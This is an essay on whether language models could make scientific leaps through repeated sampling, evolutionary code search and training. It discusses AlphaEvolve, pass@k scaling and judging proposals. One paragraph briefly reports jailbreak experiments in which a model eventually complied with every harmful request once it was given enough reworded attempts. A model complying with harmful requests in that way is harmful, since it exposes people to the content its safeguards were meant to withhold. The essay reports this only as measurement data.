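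One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It takes n such answers to single out one possibility among 2ⁿ. If the right idea is one of 2ⁿ equally likely ones, the chance p that a blind attempt finds it is 1/2ⁿ, and the search needs about 2ⁿ attempts. For 40 bits, that is about 1.1 trillion attempts. A fast computer might generate that many candidates, but a worker who spent fifteen minutes reading each one would need about 31 million years. Every bit of reliable guidance halves the search, so ten bits shorten it about a thousandfold.

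In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies this calculation to general relativity. He defends Einstein's reply to a journalist who asked what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted his theory. Einstein said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Picking out the right hypothesis from a hundred million takes about 27 bits of evidence, and a test with a one-in-a-million false positive rate would still leave about a hundred candidates. A hunch requires the same evidence, because the brain that produces it has to get its information from somewhere. Yudkowsky argues that if Einstein could think of the right equations at all, he must already have had nearly all the evidence he needed to believe them.

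His essay *Einstein's Speed* (2008) explains where that evidence came from. Einstein had almost no data about gravity that Newton's theory failed to fit, but he had noticed what the other laws of physics had in common. For example, they conserve energy and momentum and don't depend on a body's absolute speed. He assumed that the law of gravity would have the same character, which ruled out most of the candidates before anyone ran a test. On this account, most of the evidence needed for a discovery goes into making a hypothesis likely enough to be worth considering. Of the 40 bits needed, 30 raise an idea's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, and the other ten raise it to even odds.

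Yudkowsky credits Einstein with reasoning for several years without making a mistake that needed further experiments to correct. The claim is defensible as worded, because Einstein corrected his error in 1915 through calculation, but it leaves out the more than two years he spent on the wrong equations.

Readers of the earlier essay raised a better objection, which was that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may just have been the lucky one among many equally confident people. One reader supposed that for every physicist who bet on the geometry of curved spaces, dozens or hundreds bet on some other branch of mathematics. Yudkowsky grants that people mostly remember the theorists who were right, but he doubts that luck explains much, because the space of theories is so large and Einstein was right several times in a row.

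The readers' objection is more favorable to the search argument than Yudkowsky's own view, because a large number of attempts can replace luck. If Einstein had 30 bits of evidence and guessed the other ten, a few thousand equally well-informed people would probably have included someone who made the same guess. If he had evidence for all 40, more people would add nothing, and a proposer would need his understanding of physics. In both cases, most of the bits have to come from knowledge.

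Knowledge can supply many bits of evidence with very little effort. Mark Xu gives the example of a stranger asking his name. Before he answers, the odds that he is called Mark Xu are perhaps one to a million. Afterwards the stranger would happily bet on it at twenty to one, so two words have supplied about 24 bits. A language model that has read most of the scientific literature starts with a great deal of such evidence, so its chance p of reaching a new idea on each attempt may be far higher than a count of possible ideas would imply.

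We can estimate how much higher from figures in *MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026). Yang and Bing treat a hypothesis as a research background combined with one or more "inspirations", each an earlier paper that supplies a missing idea. For example, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, combines a known kind of statistical model with the chain rule from calculus. Someone blindly choosing three inspirations from about ten million papers would face about 10²¹ possibilities, or about 70 bits. Yang and Bing gave a language model only the background and had it write the hypothesis. An AI grader passed 9.46% of attempts where the real paper had needed one inspiration, 1.17% where it had needed two and 0.23% where it had needed three.

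In bits, those pass rates are 3.4, 6.4 and 8.8, compared with 23, 47 and 70 for a blind choice. The model's training had thus already removed most of the search, although each further inspiration still made success five to eight times rarer. The comparison is rough because the grader accepted partial matches. The papers were also ordinary recent research, mostly in biology and medicine, and the researchers had cited each inspiration, whereas a leap may need an idea that nobody in the field would think to cite.

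Yang and Bing also tested many more attempts. For 109 papers from October 2025, a small model wrote about 9,500 hypotheses per paper, and an AI judge compared each with a reference hypothesis. At least one attempt matched or beat the reference for about 38.5% of the papers, and the curve had flattened by then. The share was about 53% for papers with one inspiration and 8% for those with three. The comparison was uneven because the reference came from Yang and Bing's own method, which had received the true inspirations. A large q would produce a flat curve, but a set of very small values of p would look much the same after 9,500 attempts.

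### Why average coverage follows a power law

Most experiments report average coverage over a set of problems, which usually improves far more slowly than coverage on a single problem. On one problem, every attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts have failed by the same factor. If 100 attempts leave a 10% chance of failure, 200 leave 1% and 300 leave 0.1%. The average usually follows a power law, with the remaining failures after k attempts proportional to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b.

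Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show how one pattern produces the other. The simplest case is a set of problems in which p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1). About 1% of failures remain after 100 attempts and about 0.5% after 200, because the easy problems fell early and the remaining ones have a tiny p. In general, b depends on how many problems crowd together near p = 0. (The exact law concerns the negative logarithm of average coverage, which is almost equal to the failure rate once coverage is high.)

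They checked the explanation on records of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems. For each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. They also looked at jailbreaking, in which people try many wordings of a harmful request until an AI system complies. One model complied with every request within the permitted number of tries, so it had no group of very hard cases. As the explanation predicts, its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

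Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, note that under a power law with exponent b, each halving of the failures takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or about ten times as many when b is 0.3. They also prove that the coverage formula overestimates coverage when given an average p for problems that differ in difficulty. For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set and can never solve the rest. Its average p is 25%, so the formula gives 94% coverage after ten attempts, while the true coverage is about 50%.

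An average curve is therefore a poor guide to the chance of finding a leap. Someone looking for a successor to general relativity has one problem with one unknown p, and is unlikely to succeed until k gets near 1/p, even though the average curve rises smoothly as k grows. Extending the curve to more attempts also requires an assumption about how p is distributed. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that without one, n attempts per problem do not determine coverage at any larger number of attempts, even with an unlimited supply of problems.

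### What repeated sampling has achieved

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the power law well known in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem from models that are now old and weak. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. An even smaller model, Pythia-160M, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The mathematics grader checked only the final answer, so some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

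Their most practical result came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in published software. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model also fixed more than one attempt with GPT-4o, and cost $10.80 in total instead of $39.

In the same experiments, none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. By the 3/n rule, their p on a typical problem was probably below three in ten thousand. Gemma-2B, which was not a large model, solved some of the problems with an average p of two in ten thousand, so what the proposer had learned mattered more than the number of attempts.

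Newer models show a similar pattern. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small models with a much stronger one, GLM-5.2, on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Each model made 32 independent, automatically checked attempts at each task. On one set of tasks, the small model Tmax-9B trailed GLM-5.2 by 17.7 percentage points when each had one attempt and by 8.0 points when each had 32. Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of these tasks within 32 attempts, more than the 72.8% that GLM-5.2 solved on its first. On a second set, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% within 32 attempts, about the same as the 62.3% that GLM-5.2 solved on its first.

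Thirty-two attempts can therefore make up for a considerable difference in ability, provided the weaker model has a reasonable p. People already knew how to do all these tasks, so we can't use them to estimate p for an idea that nobody has had.

### Whether the attempts differ

Two independent attempts can still give the same answer, just as two throws of a heavily loaded die can match. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. On a typical problem, its answers were about as varied as if it had chosen evenly among thirteen options. They also found that its success rate on a given problem barely changed across five separate runs, so the coverage formula, which assumes a fixed p, fitted these attempts well. The model's preference for a few answers affects the result through p, which is low for any answer the model seldom gives. Training can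 strengthen this preference, and *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that gains in single-attempt success often come with lower coverage over many attempts.

Different models can favour the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and reported that the responses formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models to get more variety.

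Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with fifteen newer models and disputed the description. Of 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. A long tail used other images, from glaciers to pickpockets, and some responses used several. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Nobody had collected answers from people for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

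They also found a problem with the measure of similarity. Jiang and colleagues had counted two responses as convergent if their score on a standard similarity measure exceeded 0.8, and about 61% of pairs did. But between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt also scored above 0.8, because both responses were about the same topic. The responses do converge, but less than the original figures implied.

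One very common answer lengthens a search only modestly. Among the responses that settled on a single metaphor, about 85% chose the river. Someone looking for any other image would discard about 85 of every hundred attempts, which makes the search about seven times longer, a difference of less than three bits. That is manageable if the wanted idea is somewhere in the other 15%, but we can't tell from the river's frequency whether it is.

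Changing the prompt is an easy remedy. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to think of what most language models would write and then write something different. Measured variety rose under all five. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea's share of the responses that a labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the attempts no longer spent on the most common idea were spread evenly over all the others, a search for one of those others would need about a fifth fewer attempts, which is little help in finding a 40-bit idea.

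Mixing different models is a more promising remedy in principle, because one model may have an idea that another lacks. The gain depends on how much their gaps overlap. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses to each prompt and found that the fifty most similar came from about eight different models. That number would be one if every model had a completely distinct style, and about 22 if it made no difference which model had answered. Bay and Yearick cite a less encouraging result from a study of AI judges, in which nine different models made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. Errors of judgment are not the same as missing ideas, but if ten proposers were likewise worth only two, the ceiling in the earlier example would rise from 10% to 19%, far short of the 65% for ten independent proposers. Neither result shows how many more problems a mixed group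 solves than one model with the same total number of attempts, which is what the search argument depends on.

### Wolf's objection

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the problem is what developers train models to be. His essay *The Einstein AI model* (2025) responds to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf instead expected "a country of yes-men on servers". He had been an excellent student who could guess exam questions in advance, but to his shock he was a mediocre researcher, because he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He sees current models as the same kind of student. Developers reward them for being helpful and test them on hard questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus had to contradict everything in what Wolf calls his training dataset.

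Wolf anticipated the objection that AI had already shown originality with move 37, an AlphaGo move that astonished expert players. He regards it as a top student's answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go. In his view, inventing Go would have been an achievement on Einstein's level. He repeated this comparison when Fortune (2025) covered his views that June.

If Wolf is right, p is close to zero for the ideas that matter most, and all copies of a model share this defect, so even a million copies would fail together. This would undermine the first premise of the search argument. But Wolf argues from an analogy with school and presents no measurements, and the essay's remark that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts was about the models of early 2025.

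Obedience can also help the search, since an obedient model will question an accepted view when told to. The rewording that told models to avoid the usual metaphor did move them away from it. Adam Brown's plan to have one of many models give up simultaneity applies the same method to physics. Einstein also probably did not succeed mainly through defiance. The accepted laws of electricity and magnetism already implied that the speed of light is the same for every observer, though Wolf admires the nerve it took to assume this. In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein went further than his colleagues because he took the known laws more seriously than they did.

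A machine can easily question accepted views. If a field rests on a thousand stated assumptions, a proposer can try dropping each one in a thousand attempts and each pair in about half a million. But after dropping the right assumption, the proposer still has to find a replacement, which may take many more bits than choosing what to drop.

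## Attempts that build on earlier attempts

Independent attempts can't reuse what earlier failures got right. Suppose a discovery takes five steps, and each try at a step has a 1 in 100 chance of being correct. A person who must get all five right in one go will succeed about once in ten billion attempts (100⁵). A person who can check each step before starting the next needs about 100 tries per step on average, or 500 in all, and has a 95% chance of finishing within 915. Doubling the number of steps to ten would double the average number of tries for the person who can check each step, but the person who can't would need ten billion times as many attempts.

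This saving requires someone to recognise a correct first step while the other four are still missing. The check on each step can be quite poor, though, if there is a reliable test of the finished result. In the table's hypothetical case, the check passes every correct step but also some wrong ones, so the searcher has to build many five-step chains before one is right.

| Wrong steps that pass the check | Chance that a finished chain is right | Steps tried in all |
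|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 |
| 1% | 3% | 7,800 |
| 10% | 1 in 150,000 | 7 million |
| 50% | 1 in 330 million | 3.3 billion |
| All (no check) | 1 in 10 billion | 50 billion |

A check that accepts one wrong step in ten still makes the search about seven thousand times shorter than having no check. Rejecting correct steps can be worse. Rejecting half of them at random only doubles the work, but a check that rejects the same correct step every time stops the search. Einstein used a check of this kind in 1913, and it delayed him by more than two years.

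### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all new knowledge comes from a loop like this, which he called blind variation and selective retention. The loop needs a way to produce variations, a consistent standard for selecting among them, and a way to preserve the selected ones so that later variations can start from them. Campbell thought this described biological evolution, trial-and-error learning and creative thought. Much as an animal tries out paths by walking them, a thinker tries out ideas against a mental model of the world and discards most of them before acting.

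Campbell called a variation "blind" if whoever produces it cannot know beforehand that it will work, which does not mean it is random. He accepted that people use many shortcuts, such as eyesight, which lets them rule out a path without walking down it. But he argued that these shortcuts came from earlier rounds of blind variation and selection.

Dean Keith Simonton, also a psychologist, applied the theory to scientists' careers. He found that the number of influential papers a scientist writes in a given period is roughly proportional to the total number she writes in it, and that this hit rate does not reliably improve with experience. That is what we would expect if even experienced scientists can't tell which of their ideas will succeed. He later treated blindness as a matter of degree and proposed a formula:

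creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the chance that the thinker produces the idea at the outset, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how far she already knew it would be useful, each from 0 to 1. A useful but obvious idea scores close to zero. By this definition, the most creative ideas are also those a single attempt is least likely to reach.

The main criticism is that scientists' variations are not blind. Robert Weisberg, who has studied the records behind famous creative works, argues that people mostly build on existing work by ordinary reasoning, guided by what they know. The theory is false of most science if "blind" means that knowledge doesn't steer the variations, and true but uninformative if it only means that success is uncertain. Simonton moved to degrees of blindness, which answers the criticism by conceding much of it. Einstein's path from the falling man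 to curved geometry was certainly not blind, since most of its steps were deductions. Campbell's account of retention holds up better, because even well-guided steps are of little use to later workers unless someone keeps the good ones.

### One evolutionary search, step by step

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs this kind of loop on computer programs, using language models to produce the variations. The user supplies a problem description, a first program (which may be crude), and a scoring program that runs any candidate and returns one or more numbers.

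*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a pool of earlier programs with their scores. In each round, the system draws one program from the pool as a parent and several others as inspiration. It puts these into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the user has supplied, and asks a language model to improve the parent. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits, scores the resulting program and adds it to the pool. Scoring starts with easy tests, and only programs that do well on them go on to more demanding ones.

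If the system always chose the highest scorer as the parent, it would soon be making small changes to a single program, so it uses two older methods to keep the pool varied. One keeps the best program of each of many kinds, even if it scores lower than the overall leader. The other divides the pool into islands that develop mostly separately.

For many mathematical problems, each program in the pool is a method of searching for an answer rather than an answer itself. It has a fixed time to improve on the best answer so far. A single slow call to a language model can then produce a program that quickly searches through millions of candidates.

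The best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for real and complex numbers. Some earlier methods also took fewer than 49, but they couldn't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, as Strassen's can. Strassen's 49 had been the record for 56 years among methods that can be applied repeatedly and work for ordinary numbers.

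The search began with a standard numerical technique, and the changes that led to the new results took 15 rounds of edits. If each edit had a 1 in 100 chance of success and nobody could judge the program until all 15 were in place, the search would have needed about 10³⁰ attempts. It avoided this because the score recorded both the lowest number of multiplications a program reached and how often it did so from different random starts. A program that reached 49 multiplications more reliably than its parent could therefore count as an improvement, even though it had not reached 48.

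Novikov and colleagues also tested the system without evolution, giving the language model the same initial program every time. It did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

### The trial on mathematical problems

The same team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Most improvements were small. For instance, the record for the kissing problem in eleven dimensions rose from 592 spheres to 593.

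Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al. (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended the trial to 67 problems and reported the failures too. The system did best when the score was smooth, so that a slightly better answer got a slightly better score. In a problem that asked for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the pairs that touched, which gives no credit for cylinders that nearly touch.

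Small hints greatly improved the results. In one experiment, the system looked for the smallest possible set of points with a certain property in a finite plane of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then added the hint that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to build one. The system immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known construction. Someone looking for a leap doesn't have such hints, just as nobody in 1907 could have told Einstein that a better theory of gravity existed, let alone how much better it was.

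Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had found because it takes so long to hit on the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was "likely not the right tool to use" where progress needs a new and deep insight.

People also did most of the work of making progress visible, using their own insight before the search began. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that these experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that best guided the system towards valid solutions.

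### How much the iteration contributes

Two studies from 2026 suggest that iteration often helps less than the chain calculation implies. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The other asked for a batch, then showed the model a random selection of the programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and asked for another batch. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve trial. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and repeated batches did so on six.

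The comparison is limited because the budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. AlphaEvolve also did better than the two simple methods on the kissing problem in eleven dimensions. It reached 593 spheres, probably with a much larger budget, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Independent sampling probably did so well elsewhere because a modern language model has already learned enough in training to write a good search program in one attempt, which an evolutionary search would otherwise have to develop step by step.

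Reformulating the problem helped more than any of the search methods. For one problem, about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three of their methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. People made this change, and a leap in physics is arguably more like it than like the search that followed.

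Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the full records of 121 runs by four systems, each with 100 rounds of editing. The chain of edits from the first program to the best one typically had six edits on mathematical problems and four on competitive programming problems. Most rounds therefore went into branches that did not lead to the best program. The most common kind of edit adjusted a number in the program. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines of code added in a typical run were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same chain of edits.

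They also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard optimisation method with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the full evolutionary run, so the later rounds had mostly been an inefficient way to tune numbers.

A chain of six edits within 100 rounds, each building on the last, suggests that a typical useful edit had odds of about 1 in 17 or better. At 1 in 17 each, the chance of getting six in a row would be about 1 in 24 million, so building on earlier programs could matter a great deal if the model couldn't write the final program directly. But the runs were far shorter than AlphaEvolve's, which used thousands of model calls, and they don't show what happens when each useful step has a one-in-a-million chance.

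### The successors

Several groups have since built on AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Most such systems change how they choose parents or keep the pool varied, without changing the language model.

The strongest 2026 successor with results across several fields changes the model itself. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a single problem. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Only the model's best solution to that problem counts, so it doesn't have to do well on average or be good at other problems.

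Yuksekgonul and colleagues used an openly available model and reported new records on almost every problem they tried. These included an Erdős problem about overlapping sets and an inequality that AlphaEvolve had also improved. Their method also produced code for graphics processors that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. All the problems had graded scores, as in AlphaEvolve's trials.

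TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts per problem. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) points out that its developers did not report how well the best of the same number of attempts by the untrained model would have done with the same amount of computing, which is the comparison most relevant to the search argument. They did compare TTT-Discover with another method that learns during the search, using the same model and budget, and TTT-Discover did better.

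When attempts are scored only as right or wrong, the score doesn't show which failures came closer. A failed attempt that scores zero can still carry information, such as an error message. *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, trains the model as it works, so that it can keep learning from failures after there are too many to fit in a prompt. It is less clear how far this method can go when the failures give no clue to the right idea.

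### Where the score gives no guidance

The deeper objection is that a score can lead the search away from the idea that would solve the problem. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists who worked on artificial evolution, called such objectives deceptive. In one of their experiments, from *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze and was scored on how close it was to the exit at the end of its run. Some dead ends lay very close to the exit, while the way out at first led away from it. A search that rewarded closeness therefore filled its pool with robots stuck in those dead ends.

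In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argued that ambitious goals are usually deceptive, because the stepping stones to them don't resemble them. They had seen this on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. One visitor produced a picture of a car from another visitor's picture of an alien face. Selecting pictures only for their similarity to a car would have given no reason to keep the face.

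Gravity is a hard case for any score based on fit to observation. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and over that time its orbit turned 43 seconds of arc further than Newton's theory could explain, an error of about one part in twelve million. Fixing this error would barely have improved the score, and there was an easy way to fix it. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that Mercury's motion would come out right if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Adjusting a number is the kind of edit that Pelleriti and colleagues found most often. Hall's adjustment would have scored well on Mercury at once, but it brings a theory no closer to curved spacetime. Astronomers later rejected it because it got the moon's orbit wrong.

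Einstein's own steps would have scored badly by comparison. His 1907 equivalence principle explained none of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, since he had no complete theory to apply. The theory he and Grossmann published in 1913 explained only 18 of the missing 43 seconds. A search that kept only the best performer would have kept Hall's formula and dropped Einstein's theory, along with the formalism that, according to Janssen and Renn, led to the right equations in 1915.

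Lehman and Stanley's remedy was novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards any behaviour unlike those already in the pool. In the maze, it nearly always reached the exit, while the search that rewarded closeness rarely did. Once robots have reached all the dead ends, the only new places left to reach are along the path to the exit. AlphaEvolve compromises between novelty and score by keeping the best program of each kind. That approach could have kept the 1913 theory as the best of those that treated gravity as geometry.

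Novelty search helps to get past a misleading score, but it doesn't reduce the number of possibilities. It worked in the maze because two numbers described where a robot ended up, so there were few ways to be new. There are vastly more ways to write a new theory of gravity, and most are worthless. The search would also need a measure of how different two theories are, and even for short metaphors the usual measure often counts different ideas as alike.

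Another reply is to change the score so that it rewards unity and consistency as well as fit. Such a score would penalize a theory for every coincidence it leaves unexplained and every number set by hand. It would count heavily against Hall's exponent. It would also have penalized Newton's theory for not explaining why the two kinds of mass are equal. An agreement to one part in a billion is worth about 30 bits, far more than could be gained from Mercury's orbit. With this score, the equivalence principle might have counted as progress in 1907.

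This seems to me the better reply, but it needs care. A theorist can gain the same 30 bits by declaring the two kinds of mass equal without explaining why. Requiring consistency with special relativity rules out Newton's theory but not repairs like Poincaré's. Nordström's theory would have done well on both counts, and it was wrong. A score for unity can therefore show that the first step is an improvement and still rank a wrong theory highest. Someone also has to choose what counts as unity before the search starts, and Einstein's choice, extending relativity to accelerated motion, did not survive in the finished theory in the form he wanted.

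### Training as a way to keep progress

AlphaEvolve stores its progress in a pool of programs, while iterated amplification uses distillation to store it in the model itself. Training could take the model from completing the first step in the chain of five about once in 100 attempts to completing it almost every time, so that the next round of search can start at the second step.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, is the clearest working example. It started with only the rules of the game and an untrained neural network. Given a position, the network returned a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. To choose a move, the program used these outputs to guide a search through many possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network had suggested. The program played games against itself using this search. DeepMind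 then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and used the improved network to guide the next search. After three days of this, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Christiano offered AlphaGo as a model of how amplification could work, with the search as the amplification step and the training as the distillation step. Yudkowsky disputed the comparison. He agreed that the network learns to reproduce some of what a longer search would reveal, and that this makes the next search stronger. But in his view the program stays directed at winning because the search ends in an exact test of who won. Christiano's scheme has no such outside test.

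Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary Go program that improves its move somewhat if it runs for longer. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the program reaches after 100 cycles, then runs the program from there for another 200, trains again, and so on. If the original program would eventually stop improving, this procedure would too. Nothing in it corrects the program when it misjudges a move. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only to the extent that the system being amplified could already become very smart given unlimited running time.

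Christiano accepted that limit but expected people to meet it, so the dispute moves from Go to human judgment. Yudkowsky is right that knowing who won each game provides information that no amount of consulting copies could. In science, a proof checker or an experiment can provide such information, and the search argument is compatible with using either. But if there is no such test, or it comes only at the very end, as the 1919 eclipse results did for general relativity, the comparison with AlphaGo gives little support, and the case for amplification depends on H's ability to recognise progress.

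### Whether training extends what a model can reach

Training on successes might let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only help it find, in fewer attempts, solutions it would have found anyway. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually solved more problems.

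A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first on 50% of attempts and the second on 1%, and training changes those rates to 90% and zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from about 26% to 45%. But with 300 attempts at each problem, average coverage falls from about 98% to 50%.

This kind of training can reward a success only if one occurs among the attempts. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem that it solves once in a thousand tries, there is a 98% chance that all of them fail. With a right-or-wrong score, the model then learns nothing from that problem, while training keeps reinforcing whatever worked on easier ones. With 512 attempts per training step, as in TTT-Discover, the chance of at least one success would be 40%.

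Critics replied that coverage overstates the original models' ability. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that many of the original models' successes on mathematics after many attempts were right answers reached by faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models still led at large numbers of attempts. This is a serious concern for the search argument, because a right answer reached by luck doesn't help someone who needs a theory.

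Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that earlier studies had not trained their models for long enough. They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and took steps to keep its answers varied. On some tasks, including unfamiliar logic puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the original failed on every attempt. The original's chance of success may not have been exactly zero, but raising it from too small to observe to a usable level would be enough for the search argument.

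The results from 2026 are mixed. The losses of coverage in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* fit what Yue and colleagues found. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* reports that a model trained during its attempts at code-writing tasks did best after one or two training steps. Further training narrowed it too much to a few solutions, and changing the learning rate did not fix this. TTT-Discover trained for about fifty steps and set records, but it made far more attempts per step, used special measures to keep them varied, and looked for one excellent solution instead of a good average. Its records are hard to explain as memory, because the solutions were better than any previously known. It is still unclear whether the original model would have found them with the same amount of computing.

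Yue and colleagues also found that a model could learn to solve a wider range of problems from the solutions of a stronger model. Distillation is closer to this than to training a model on its own lucky successes, provided that the amplified system is stronger than the model inside it. AlphaGo Zero met that condition because its search kept finding better moves than its network did alone. A tree of workers facing a physics question would meet it only by producing or recognising ideas that its members seldom produce or recognise on their own.

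## Recognising a correct theory among many proposals

Independent attempts and chains of attempts both produce many proposals, and someone has to pick out the right one. The third premise of the search argument is that a competent judge can do this.

### Finding and checking

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A person who tries the primes in order has to test 24 of them to discover that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but can check that answer with one multiplication. The gap widens quickly for longer numbers. Nobody knows how to make an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen thousand-digit number within a lifetime, but the same computer can check the factors in a fraction of a second.

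Factoring has this gap because everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as a right answer and how to test for it. To judge a new theory of gravity, people have to rely on whatever evaluators they have. These differ in reliability and cost, and the table lists them roughly from most to least reliable.

| Evaluator | Typical mistake | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Confirms a valid proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its writer intended | Seconds to hours of computing |
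| Program that tests or scores | Passes an answer that fails on cases nobody included | Seconds to hours of computing |
| Experiment | Can't separate theories that predict the same result | Hours to years |
| Expert | Overlooks an error, or distrusts an idea because it is unfamiliar | Days to months |
| Language model as judge | Accepts a plausible wrong answer, and does so again when asked again | Seconds |

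A proof checker is nearly ideal for a search because it rejects invalid proofs, and if it fails to confirm a valid one, the searcher can generate another. But it tests only whether conclusions follow from assumptions. It would have caught the flaw in Einstein's 1914 proof that his draft equations were the only possible ones, but not his false assumption that space near the sun is flat. Testing an assumption about the world requires observation, which may take years to arrange.

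### When most accepted proposals are wrong

Suppose one proposal in a million is right, and the evaluator accepts every right proposal but also one wrong proposal in a thousand. Out of a million proposals, it will accept on average one that is right and about a thousand that are wrong, so an accepted proposal has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With ten million proposals, that chance stays the same, because the evaluator would accept about ten right ones and ten thousand wrong ones.

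| Wrong proposals that the evaluator accepts | Chance that an accepted proposal is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

An accepted proposal has even odds of being correct only if the evaluator accepts wrong proposals about as rarely as the proposer produces correct ones. A one-in-a-million idea needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and this evaluator supplies ten.

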